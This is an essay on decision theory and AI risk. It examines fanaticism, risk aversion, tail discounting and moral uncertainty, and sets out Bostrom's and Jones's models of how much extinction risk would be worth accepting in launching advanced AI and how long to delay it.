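A lexical view of suffering can require giving up a near-certain utopia to avoid a tiny chance of one tortured life. People who weigh good and bad equally have a similar problem if they put no limit on value, because a tiny chance of something enormous can outweigh everything else. *No Easy Eutopia* describes a choice between a guaranteed common-sense utopia in our solar system and a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise. If value grows with the number of well-used stars, the utopia is worth about 10⁻²² of a near-best future and the gamble about 10⁻⁵, so the gamble is about 10¹⁷ times as good. Someone who instead rates the utopia at 0.0001 would refuse this gamble but accept one with odds slightly above 0.01%.

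Fanaticism is more general than a preference for this gamble. It is the view that, for any sure good and any probability above zero, there is some finite prize large enough to make that chance of the prize better than the sure good. Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2020) illustrates it with a donor who has $2,000. The money can prevent one death from malaria for certain, or it can pay for research into computers made of positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has a tiny chance, perhaps one in 10¹⁰⁰, of leading to infinitely many blissful lives. Funding the research has the higher expected value, and still would if the $2,000 could save a billion people from malaria.

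Risk-weighted expected utility doesn't avoid fanaticism. It multiplies the value of a prize by r(p), a weight that depends on the prize's probability p, so a large enough prize still outweighs a sure good. If r(p) = p², someone would take a one-in-a-million chance of a prize over a sure good only if the prize were more than a trillion times as valuable. A risk-neutral person would need it to be more than a million times as valuable.

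### The devil's 50,000 trades

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) argue that every alternative to fanaticism is also hard to accept. They imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with a probability of 0.999, then for one worth 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. After 50,000 trades, the person holds a ticket worth 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than a one in 10²¹ chance of working, and dies that night.

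The paradox has three steps:

1. Each ticket is better than the one before, since the prize is ten times as large and only 0.1% less likely.
2. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C (transitivity).
3. The last ticket is therefore better than the first.

Beckstead and Thomas call accepting the conclusion recklessness, which is nearly the same as fanaticism. Rejecting step 1 is timidity, which means refusing at some point to accept a slightly lower probability of winning, however large the prize. Someone can also reject transitivity, but then every ticket except the last is worse than the next one, and the last is a terrible choice, so the ranking is no help in choosing a ticket.

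Timidity has some strange results, though it may look like the easiest of these to accept. Suppose a raffle has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives, and a timid person won't exchange it for a 9.9% chance of saving more lives, however many. If the raffle is changed so that a winning ticket saves 10,000 people 99% of the time and 999 people the rest of the time, that is surely an improvement. After a thousand such changes in total, each multiplying the larger number by ten and reducing the smaller number by one, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and otherwise saves nobody. If every change was an improvement, the timid person was wrong to refuse the exchange.

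A limit on value doesn't keep people away from long shots either. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide a horrible past. If the past was as good as it seems, the world is already close to the limit, and helping everyone alive adds almost nothing. If the past was horrible, helping a few people adds more. Someone who thinks value is limited may therefore choose a policy that helps just a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true.

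### Wilkinson's argument and Russell's reply

Wilkinson's main argument for fanaticism relies on uncertainty about things nobody can change. Suppose someone rejects fanaticism and won't give up one sure unit of good for a one-in-a-million chance of any prize, however large. They are also unsure how good life was in the ancient Indus Valley, and their uncertainty follows a Cauchy distribution (a bell-shaped curve with very thick tails) with a scale of a million units.

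We can compare the two options by how likely each is to lift the world's total value past a given level. The sure unit does so only if the total would otherwise fall less than one unit short. For a level at the middle of the distribution, the chance of this is about three in ten million. The long shot has a one-in-a-million chance of yielding its prize, which can make up any shortfall if it is large enough. Since the total has a one-half chance of otherwise falling short of the middle level, the long shot has about a five in ten million chance of lifting it past that level. The long shot is also more likely than the sure unit to lift the total past any other level, so it stochastically dominates the sure unit.

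Now suppose that years of archaeology could reveal exactly how good life in the Indus Valley was. Whatever the archaeologists found would add the same value to both options, so this person would go back to thinking that the long shot is no better than the sure unit. They know this before any digging starts. Wilkinson thinks it is deeply irrational to prefer an option while knowing that one would stop preferring it after learning more, and that accepting fanaticism is better.

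Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, replies that fanatics do the same thing. If fanaticism is true, we can construct a gamble that is better than each of its prizes by making the prizes grow fast enough as they become less likely. If two such gambles are independent and the second has slightly better prizes, then the second is better by stochastic dominance. But whichever prize the second gamble yields, that prize is worse than a chance to play the first. So a fanatic who prefers the second gamble knows that, whatever its result, learning it would make her prefer the first.

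Russell finds a similar flaw in another of Beckstead and Thomas's arguments, which assumes that events in distant galaxies can't affect which of our options is best. Lottery W creates two happy lives with probability 1/2, four with probability 1/4, eight with probability 1/8, and so on. Lotteries X and Y have the same probabilities but create one life fewer in each outcome, so W is better than either. A coin flip can link the three lotteries. On heads, X creates one life and Y creates twice as many as W, minus one. On tails, X and Y swap. Together, X and Y then always create as many lives as two copies of W. If distant events were always irrelevant, a copy of W here and another in a distant galaxy would be better than X here and Y there, but the totals are identical.

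These replies don't show that fanaticism is false, and Russell says he doesn't know whether it is. Restricted versions of both principles still support fanaticism. One restricted version covers only gambles with finitely many outcomes, though it is hard to see why distant events should be irrelevant only in those cases. But Wilkinson's argument loses most of its force, since the inconsistency he wanted to avoid arises whether we accept fanaticism or reject it.

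### Moderate chances and tiny ones

The Indus Valley calculation also suggests when we are no longer required to take a long shot. If the background uncertainty has a Cauchy distribution, the long shot is guaranteed to dominate the sure good when the distribution's scale is at least the sure good divided by the long shot's probability. So with a scale of a billion units, a one-in-a-billion chance of a large enough prize dominates one sure unit, but a one-in-a-trillion chance isn't guaranteed to.

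Tarsney proposes a general theory on which people may choose any option that no other option stochastically dominates. Because we are very uncertain how much good there is in the rest of the universe, the theory requires us to follow expected value when the probabilities are moderate. When a payoff is astronomical and its probability tiny, often neither option dominates, so we may take the gamble or decline it. According to Wilkinson, Tarsney argues that the requirement covers many choices with probabilities down to one in a billion, and probably much lower.

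Wilkinson thinks the permission to refuse the long shot has little practical importance. Nobody knows exactly how uncertain to be about the universe, and he argues that giving some credence to sufficiently wide distributions is enough to make the long shot dominate. But that doesn't seem to be enough. Suppose half of someone's credence goes to a Cauchy distribution with a scale of only a thousand units. A sure unit then has at least a one-in-6,300 chance of lifting the total past the middle level, which a one-in-a-billion long shot can't match.

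### Ignoring small probabilities

A simpler way to avoid fanaticism is to treat small enough probabilities as zero, as Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed in 1714. Wilkinson discusses two recent defences. Nick Smith argues that people can't calculate with perfect precision, so any rule that lets them ignore outcomes with a probability of zero must allow a small margin of error. Wilkinson answers that the new rule would need its own margin of error, and so on until people could ignore everything. (Smith's preferred version adjusts the margin to each gamble, and doesn't rule out fanaticism.)

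Bradley Monton argues that maximising expected value works well only over a long run of gambles, and people don't live long enough for very unlikely gambles to succeed. Wilkinson replies that this may justify caution about one's own life, but that countless people make choices that affect the world. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, argues that nearly everyone would prefer us to maximise expected value consistently over a long series of choices. These replies are weaker for extinction, which can happen only once. Ten thousand attempts that each have a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding still leave about a 99% chance that all of them fail.

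The most serious problem with ignoring small probabilities is that the results depend on how one divides up the outcomes. A 5% chance of AI catastrophe consists of a vast number of more specific possibilities, such as a takeover by one particular system on one particular day. If each of these has a probability below the threshold, someone who describes the future in enough detail will ignore the whole 5%. They would also ignore ordinary futures and utopias for the same reason.

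Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version called tail discounting, which ranks outcomes by value and uses the extremes only to break ties. An outcome is extremely bad if the chance of getting it or anything worse is below the threshold, and extremely good if the chance of getting it or anything better is. Dividing outcomes more finely then makes no difference, but the threshold creates two problems. Creating 10⁸⁰ good lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating one good life with a probability just above it. And if the threshold is 0.00001, a 0.000011 chance of a large enough prize is still better than any sure good.

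Tail discounting depends on how likely an outcome is, not on how much one person can change its likelihood. In the running example, extinction has a 20% chance, which is too likely to be ignored. A donation that lowers this chance by a billionth of a percentage point therefore counts almost exactly as much as it would under expected value. To dismiss the donation, a donor would have to apply the threshold to the difference they make, which has the same faults as other kinds of difference-making risk aversion.

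A person can ignore tiny probabilities and still support work on extinction risk for the sake of the far future. According to *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, the philosopher Petra Kosonen also thinks that discounting small probabilities leaves room for longtermism.

### Is the worry one-sided?

Russell distinguishes positive fanaticism, about tiny chances of great goods, from negative fanaticism, about tiny chances of great losses. He thinks someone who accepts one will naturally, though not inevitably, accept the other. If a tiny chance of creating enormous numbers of happy people can justify a gamble, then a tiny chance of enormous numbers of miserable people can justify a sacrifice to prevent it.

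| What has a tiny probability | For a fanatic | With tail discounting |
|---|---|---|
| An astronomically good future | Can outweigh any sure good | Only breaks ties |
| An astronomically bad future | Can outweigh any sure loss | Only breaks ties |
| One donor's success in preventing a fairly likely extinction | Can outweigh any sure good, if the future is big enough | Counts, unless the donor applies the threshold to their own contribution |

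One can avoid fanaticism by putting a limit on value, but Beckstead and Thomas find a lower limit less plausible than an upper one, because further years of misery don't seem to become less bad. They add that timidity about bad outcomes leads to extreme risk-seeking. For example, tail discounting would, near its threshold, accept far more suffering in exchange for a slightly lower chance that any occurs. Someone who accepts only an upper limit is still fanatical about extremely bad outcomes, though no longer about extremely good ones, so this view favours preventing catastrophe only if the catastrophe is a future full of suffering.

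Tail discounting can have the opposite effect. In Pettigrew's argument that risk-averse people should prefer extinction, the long miserable future has a probability of one in 10 million and the long happy one a probability of one in 100,000. A threshold of one in a million removes only the miserable future, while a threshold of one in 10,000 removes both, leaving extinction and the middling future. Either way, no remaining outcome is worse than extinction, so even a very risk-averse donor should support survival. But this result depends on the very low probability Pettigrew gives the miserable future. No reasonable threshold would remove the 1% chance of dystopia in the running example.

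Rejecting fanaticism also doesn't undermine the case for improving the futures in which humanity survives. A value of 0.1 for Flourishing could come from a one-in-ten chance of a best feasible future, so neither side of MacAskill's 36-fold comparison has to rely on a tiny probability. The case would weaken if most of the value came from, say, a one-in-a-billion chance of a future vastly better than the rest.

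### The chance of catastrophe and the chance of preventing it

People who call it fanatical to worry about AI catastrophe confuse its probability with the tiny probabilities that fanaticism involves. MacAskill puts the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe this century at more than 80% and says this view seems widely held, citing a survey of AI researchers and two forecasting projects. That is consistent with a risk of several per cent or more. Even a 1% risk would be 10,000 times as large as a one-in-a-million threshold for ignoring small probabilities.

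The tiny probability is the chance that one person's work prevents the catastrophe. Russell reports Bostrom's argument that lowering existential risk by one part in 10²⁴ would be better than saving 100,000 lives, even though the effort would almost certainly achieve nothing. But people often act on small chances. In another of Russell's examples, Kayla has a cough that is probably an allergy, but she skips her mother's birthday party in case it is COVID-19 and she infects her grandfather. Her choice seems right because the stakes are high and the odds, though low, are not absurdly low.

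Work on AI risk could resemble either case, depending on how much it achieves. Suppose 10,000 people work for ten years, at a total cost of $20 billion, and lower the risk of human extinction by one percentage point. The average worker then lowers it by one in a million. With about 8 billion people alive, that saves 8,000 lives in expectation for $2 million, or $250 per life, compared with $2,000 in Wilkinson's example of malaria nets. If the whole effort lowered the risk by only an eighth of a percentage point, it would also cost $2,000 per life. These figures are invented, but they count only people alive today, so someone who accepts them doesn't need an astronomical prize to justify the work.

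Treating each worker's one-in-a-million effect as zero would also make the result depend on how one divides the work. The whole programme's effect of one percentage point is well above any plausible threshold, and it is hard to see why it should count as zero when 10,000 people share the task.

### What remains without cosmic stakes

Governments can act on a large enough scale that their effects aren't tiny. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023) that standard cost-benefit analysis supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes than governments do, without relying on longtermism. They add that an argument from the value of the far future would be unsuitable for a democratic government, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

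For example, suppose a country of 340 million people values preventing one death at $10 million. Cutting the risk of everyone there dying by a tenth of a percentage point would prevent 340,000 deaths in expectation, which is worth $3.4 trillion. The country should be willing to pay up to that amount even if it gives no weight to foreigners or people not yet born. Measures that cost a hundredth as much would be well worth funding, provided they lower the risk by that much.

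If we leave out the far future, AI is still a much smaller problem than it is on MacAskill's view. A 5% chance that AI kills everyone amounts to 400 million expected deaths among people alive today, and counting people born over the next century might roughly double the loss. That loss is enormous by the standards of ordinary policy but negligible compared with the loss of 10²² stars' worth of good lives.

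AI's possible benefits shrink too, and whether preventing catastrophe becomes relatively more important depends on how much they shrink. If the best AI could do for people alive today is to make the rest of their lives twice as good, an ordinary future is worth half as much as a great one, and the survival project gains nine times as much as the quality project. But if AI could extend people's healthy lives from 40 more years to 1,000, and each year is worth the same, an ordinary future is worth only 0.04 of a great one. The quality project then gains about 2.7 times as much as the survival project, even counting only people alive today.

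## When does risk aversion favour taking the gamble on advanced AI?

If AI could give people alive today hundreds of extra healthy years, refusing to build it would deprive them of the chance of those years. Caution is a reason to refuse a gamble only when the alternative is safer. Without advanced AI, people will still die of old age, and a pandemic or a nuclear war might kill them sooner.

In the running example, launching an advanced AI could be the survival project. Suppose other technologies give humanity a 20% chance of extinction, and an AI that could defend people against them would lower the total risk, including the risk from the AI itself, to 11%. A risk-averse person should then be keener to launch it than a risk-neutral one. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) describes such choices as a trade-off between state risks, which last as long as people stay in a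 vulnerable state, and transition risks, which come from leaving it.

Risk aversion favours launching in this example because AI makes the worst outcome less likely. A more common argument for building advanced AI soon is that, although it might raise the risk of extinction, people alive today have so much to gain that even fairly cautious ones should take the chance.

### Surgery for a fatal condition

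Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to heart surgery, rather than to Russian roulette as some critics do. A patient with advanced heart disease might live a few more months without an operation. Surgery could kill them today, but if it works they gain many years. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure most of what kills them, including ageing.

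He adopts a person-affecting stance for the paper, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. He also sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as aliens, digital minds and the possibility that we live in a simulation.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 worldwide and the median age is a little over 30, so he assumes that people have 40 years left on average. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have about a 0.07% chance of dying each year. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk that low, they could expect to live another 1/0.0007 years, or about 1,400. Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if:

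(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

In Bostrom's model, launching advanced AI would raise life expectancy at any risk below about 97%. Bostrom has said in reply to critics that he doesn't mean a 97% risk is acceptable. The result concerns only life expectancy and depends on the model's assumptions, which leave out diminishing returns and differences between people.

Diminishing returns lower the break-even risk but keep it above zero. On a square-root scale, 1,400 years are worth about 5.9 times as much as 40 years, instead of 35 times. The table shows the break-even risk for several ways of valuing extra years. Its last column uses Bostrom's more modest case, in which AI adds 20 years.

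| How people value extra years | Break-even risk if AI gives them 1,400 years | Break-even risk if AI gives them 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 97% | 33% |
| Square root of the number of years | 83% | 18% |
| Levelling off, x / (1 + x), with 40 years as one unit | 49% | 17% |
| Years count equally, but with a 3% yearly discount | 44% | 15% |

Risk-weighted expected utility with a probability weighting of p² gives the same break-even risks as a square-root utility function. Impatience matters more than either form of risk aversion, because a 3% discount rate makes most of the 1,400 years nearly worthless today. The amount of extra life matters most. If AI adds only 20 years, a person whose valuation of life levels off should accept no more than a one-in-six risk.

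Bostrom accepts that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. If the value of a life rises with the square root of its length, someone would need a 71% chance of winning to take that bet. The health-economics studies he relies on suggest milder risk aversion, with value rising with length to the power of about 0.74. Someone with this attitude would take the bet with a chance of winning just above 60%, and their break-even risk for the gamble on advanced AI would be 93%.

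All these figures exclude outcomes worse than death. Suppose the launch also has a 10% chance of giving people 1,400 years of misery, each as bad as a happy year is good. The break-even chance of extinction then falls from 97% to 77% for a risk-neutral person, but from 83% to 43% for someone who uses p². A risk-averse person therefore has good reason to ask whether AI could lead to something worse than death, as well as how likely it is to kill everyone.

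### How long to wait

Patients can sometimes postpone an operation until surgeons get better at it. Bostrom's next models suppose that safety research steadily lowers the risk of a launch. Let m₀ be people's yearly risk of death before the launch (1/40), m₁ their yearly risk after a successful one (1/1,400), and r the rate at which research reduces the danger. To maximise life expectancy, people should launch once the chance of catastrophe has fallen to:

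(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

If they wait longer than this, more life is lost to ordinary deaths than the safer launch saves. The table applies the formula to an AI that would have a 50% chance of killing everyone if launched today.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

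Long delays make sense in this model only if the initial risk is high and research reduces it at a moderate pace. If research is very slow, the reduction in risk doesn't justify the deaths that occur during the wait. Very fast research is soon finished, so a long delay is unnecessary.

Bostrom then adds other considerations one at a time. The next table shows the case in which the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, with his medium values.

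| What the model includes | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Length of life only | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Also a 3% yearly discount | 11.3 years | 15% |
| Also life twice as good after a successful launch | 6.7 years | 25% |
| Also diminishing returns (power of 0.74) | 8.4 years | 21% |

In this case, diminishing returns postpone the launch by less than two years. No improvement in life after the launch, however large, could justify launching at a risk above 34%, because a short wait makes people more likely to live to enjoy it.

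Research may not progress steadily, though. Bostrom expects it to speed up once companies have a system capable of superintelligence and can study it directly. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, and then a long slowdown as the easier problems run out. In most of his scenarios, the best plan, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to build such a system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before fully deploying it.

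Testing can work better than fixing a launch date in advance. In another model, the decision-maker starts by treating seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, as equally likely. Each time research cuts the risk by a further fifth, they run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to the remaining risk. The best policy is to launch early after repeated passes and keep waiting after repeated failures. These tests separate terrible systems from tolerable ones, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. They also help only if the people in charge are willing to act on a failure.

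Extending lives without superintelligence would also reduce what people lose by waiting. Suppose ordinary medicine raised people's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 400. If the model counts only length of life, the best delay in the same case would rise from 9.4 years to about 32, and the risk at launch would fall to 1.7%. Bostrom accepts that such a breakthrough would justify a much longer wait, but he considers the breakthrough more plausible if superintelligence is still several decades away.

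### Should the old and the sick decide?

An average across people hides the conflict between those with different life expectancies. Suppose one person can expect to live 10 more years and another 60, and each faces a constant yearly risk of death. If the risk from launching AI starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, the first person should want to launch in about four months, when the risk is 48%, while the second should want to wait nearly 13 years, until it is 13%.

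Many people hold the prioritarian view that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is badly off. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch of advanced AI, since people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and are less able to wait. He notes that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich ones, even though their populations are younger.

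The argument depends on what counts as being badly off. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living far beyond that age adds little. This view would prioritise the young and favour much later dates. Bostrom replies that old age seems unattractive mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

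He also decides who is badly off by looking at how people would fare without superintelligence. A prioritarian could instead give priority to whoever ends up worst off. If a launch killed everyone, the worst off would be the children, who would have had the shortest lives. This gives such a prioritarian an extra reason for caution, which could outweigh the extra concern for people who are old today.

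### Future people and consent

These calculations leave out everyone who might be born later. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, is dismayed that Bostrom omits them, since Bostrom's earlier work did much to make the far future a moral concern. Häggström holds Bostrom responsible for choosing which view to publish on first, even though Bostrom could say he was only working out what one view implies.

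Counting future people greatly changes the best time to launch. If what matters is whether humanity has a long future, the risk in waiting is the yearly chance that some other disaster ends humanity, which is much lower than each person's yearly chance of dying. In Binder's model, as Bostrom summarises it, one should launch when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals that background risk. For the AI whose danger starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, a background risk of 0.1% a year makes the best delay about 38 years, with a risk at launch of just under 1%. If the background risk is 1% a year, the best delay is about 17 years.

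Attitudes to risk don't affect these dates, because the only two possible outcomes are a long future and no future. The disagreement between 9 years and 38 years is therefore about whose interests count.

Bostrom has defended his choice by saying that the person-affecting stance might be one part of a more plausible overall view, and that it helps to study the parts separately. That is reasonable for a philosophy paper. The surgery comparison is harder to defend, because surgery risks only the patient's life, while advanced AI also puts later generations at risk.

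Patients also consent to their operations. Häggström thinks most people would be baffled by an offer of a thousand-year life in exchange for even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030. He considers it unacceptably paternalistic for an advocate of launching to reply that such people don't understand their own interests, when everyone might die. He accepts that requiring everybody's consent would amount to a ban, but he asks for the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population.

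Bostrom notes that grandparents may want a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, while younger people may want an earlier one for the sake of their parents, and he expects these wishes roughly to cancel out. They cancel only because he limits this concern to people who are already alive. Someone who wants humanity to continue after their own death has a preference that no number of extra years of life would satisfy, and respecting existing people means giving that preference some weight.

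Treating extinction as a large number of separate deaths raises a further problem. Bostrom notes that x in his simple model can be read more generally as the expected share of the population that dies, so the model gives the same score to a 97% chance that everybody dies and to the certain death of 97% of people. Hardly anyone would kill 97% of humanity to give the rest very long lives, even though the survivors could at least have descendants. Bostrom answers that deliberately killing people may be different from allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers match, and that some people object to such unequal results. Both points may explain why killing 97% of people seems worse, but they don't make the chance of extinction seem any better.

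### Why riches are a poor reward for risking extinction

Suppose AI made people much richer but didn't extend their lives. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much extinction risk such growth would be worth. The economist gives a person who consumes an amount c each year the yearly utility:

u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

Being dead has a utility of 0. The parameter γ measures risk aversion about consumption, and a higher γ means that extra money loses its value faster. If γ is 1, yearly utility is ū + log c, which grows slowly but without limit as consumption c rises. If γ is above 1, yearly utility can never exceed ū, however rich people get.

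Jones chooses ū to fit the value Americans place on their lives. A typical estimate is $250,000 for a year of life, or about six times the average person's yearly consumption of $40,000. If γ is 2 and today's consumption is set to 1, ū is 7, so a year of life has a utility of 6 today and would have a utility of 7 with infinite wealth. Even infinite wealth would therefore raise the utility of a year of life by only a sixth, while extinction would reduce it to zero.

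In his first model, AI raises growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance of killing everyone each year it runs. If γ is 1, society should run it for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and carries a one-in-three risk of extinction. If γ is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the total risk is 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, society should switch the AI off immediately for either value of γ.

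People in poor countries have more to gain from extra consumption, so Jones expects them to accept larger gambles than people who are already rich. Age and illness have a similar effect in Bostrom's model.

In his second model, adopting AI carries a one-time extinction risk. He compares growth of 10% a year with a "singularity" that immediately makes consumption infinite. In some cases AI also cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth taking in each case.

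| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ at 2, even infinite wealth justifies a risk of only 7.1%. If incomes would otherwise stay at today's level for ever, it would justify a risk of 14%. The lower figure reflects ordinary growth of 2% a year, which would eventually bring people much of the same benefit anyway.

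Longer lives change the result because extra years of life don't lose value in this model the way extra money does. Jones writes that deaths avoided and extinction risk are "in the same units". He discounts future benefits at an effective rate that includes the death rate, so halving the death rate lowers the effective rate from 2% to 1.5% and makes the future worth a third more. That alone would justify a 25% risk of losing it, which accounts for most of the 26.5% to 30% in the last two rows.

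If AI brings only wealth, people who care more about the distant future accept less risk. When Jones lowers the discount rate, the acceptable risk for γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, and it approaches zero as the effective discount rate approaches zero. But if AI also lengthens lives, the acceptable risk instead rises to 91%.

The 91% figure is doubtful because Jones holds the birth rate fixed. Lower mortality then makes the population grow faster forever, and with so little discounting, the extra people account for most of the total. In Jones's simpler example, where the same number of people are born each year, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of at most 50%. If a life's value rose with the square root of its length, the limit would be 29%. Both figures are still far above the risk that growth alone could justify when γ is 2 or more.

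Jones acknowledges that his model treats a 10% chance of human extinction like the certain death of 10% of the population, and that many people would want to be more careful about extinction. He also leaves out the possibility of making AI safer first. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024) extends the model to include pauses. According to a correction in August 2025, a coding error had affected the results on when to pause, and pausing is the best choice in some of the cases.

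Society could also pay to reduce the risk. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) lists his later paper on this question, *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* His earlier figures suggest the amount could be large. He valued a typical American life at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death would be worth about $100,000 per person, or two and a half years of average consumption. A country that refused to spend a small fraction of that on effective safety measures could hardly claim to have weighed the gamble's costs and benefits carefully.

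### When things can hardly get worse

A limit on how bad the world can be gives people who believe it is already terrible a different reason to gamble. If the function x / (1 + x) also applies to bad futures, with a lower limit of −1, each extra unit of badness subtracts less value than the last. These people would therefore lose little if the gamble failed.

Suppose a person thinks farmed and wild animals suffer so much that the world contains nine more units of bad than of good, which gives it a value of −0.9. An AI project is a 50–50 gamble. If it fails, it spreads suffering across the galaxy and raises the net bad to 9,000 units. If it succeeds, it creates enough happiness to reduce the net bad to three units.

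| | Net units of bad | Value with a lower limit | Value without a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No project | 9 | −0.9 | −9 |
| Project fails | 9,000 | −0.9999 | −9,000 |
| Project succeeds | 3 | −0.75 | −3 |
| Average for the gamble | 4,501.5 | −0.875 | −4,501.5 |

With the lower limit, the gamble is better than doing nothing, since −0.875 is above −0.9. It would still be better if failure meant a trillion units of bad. This is really risk-seeking, although it comes from the same curve that makes people careful when the world is good. (Pettigrew's risk-averse donors might also tolerate a dangerous AI project, but only one that was likely to end in extinction and not in misery.)

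Without the lower limit, the person would refuse the gamble but would be fanatical about tiny chances of vast suffering. Both this fanaticism and the recklessness that comes with the limit are hard to accept. The recklessness seems worse for decisions about AI, because it would permit a despairing minority to risk creating enormous numbers of miserable beings for a modest improvement.

### Slowing down in practice

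Bostrom's models describe the best date for advanced AI if someone could control when it arrives, but nobody can. He says the models don't support any particular policy by themselves, partly because attempts to slow AI could go wrong. A pause that came too early might discredit later ones. A national ban that exempted the armed forces could move research into secret military projects, and an international ban might become permanent or require oppressive enforcement. If chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, progress afterwards could be dangerously sudden.

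Bostrom is most favourable to a leading company using up its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But he put the leaders' advantage at only a few months, much shorter than the delays of several years that are often best in his own models when the initial risk is high. Longer delays would need some agreement between companies or governments.

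In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for such cooperation in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate on the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Staff at AI laboratories also called for slower development that year. Earlier in 2026, Häggström had criticised both Bostrom and Amodei as advocates of speed, Amodei because he insisted in *The Adolescence of Technology* on pushing AI capabilities forward despite a long list of dangers.

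Bostrom advises developing AI quickly until it is close to superintelligence, then slowing down. The calls to slow down conflict with the first part of this advice, but how far they conflict with the second depends on how close current systems are to superintelligence. If current systems are similar enough for safety research on them to carry over, slowing down now would give researchers extra time when he thinks it is most valuable. If superintelligence will work quite differently, researchers would learn less from the extra time, and about 170,000 people would still die on each day of the delay.

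## What should someone do who is unsure which of these views is right?

Few people are certain whether value has a limit, how much more suffering matters than happiness, or how cautious to be on behalf of everyone, but they still have to decide what to do about AI. They could follow the view they find most likely, but which view that is depends on how finely they divide the views. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) describes someone who is 90% confident in utilitarianism, split equally between ten versions of it, and 10% confident in egoism. Each version of utilitarianism gets only 9%, so under this rule they should act as an egoist. Another approach is to choose the option most likely to be right, but this ignores how much is at stake on each view.

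The main alternative is to treat uncertainty about values like uncertainty about facts. The person multiplies an option's value on each view by their confidence in that view, then adds up the results. This makes sense only if value can be measured in the same units across the different views.

### Two options and three views

Moorhouse and MacAskill show how much depends on the units. They imagine someone who must choose between a safety-focused option and an upside-focused one, and who divides their confidence equally between three utilitarian views. Value has no limit on the first view, both an upper and a lower limit on the second, and only an upper limit on the third.

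| Future | No limit | Upper and lower limits | Upper limit only | Chance with safety-focused option | Chance with upside-focused option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5% | 70% |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 90% | 0% |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5% | 20% |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 | 0% | 10% |

If "eutopia" means the best feasible future and "dystopia" the worst, the options have these expected values:

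| Option | No limit | Upper and lower limits | Upper limit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-focused | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Upside-focused | 0.60 | 0.60 | −999 |

The averages are 0.53 for the safety-focused option and −333 for the upside-focused one. This large advantage for safety depends on assuming that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three views, which the views themselves don't require. Each view's numbers represent only how it ranks gambles. Multiplying all of one view's numbers by 10,000 leaves its rankings unchanged but gives it 10,000 times as much influence on the average.

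Moorhouse and MacAskill also compare the views in pairs. The view with no limit and the view with only an upper limit both count every additional bad thing in full, so it is natural to suppose they agree about how bad the worst future is. Making them agree means multiplying the first view's numbers by 10,000. The two views with an upper limit agree about every choice between futures better than extinction, so their numbers can stay as they are.

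The table shows the average value of each option under several assumptions about what the three views have in common. The units differ between rows.

| What the views agree about | Safety-focused | Upside-focused |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between extinction and the best future | 0.53 | −333 |
| Gap between the worst future and extinction | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Gap between the worst and best futures | 0.27 | 0.33 |
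| Pairwise comparisons | 167 | 1,667 |

A fifth method gives every view the same variance, meaning that the values each view assigns to possible futures are spread out by the same amount. Moorhouse and MacAskill report that this produces a near tie, with the safety-focused option slightly ahead.

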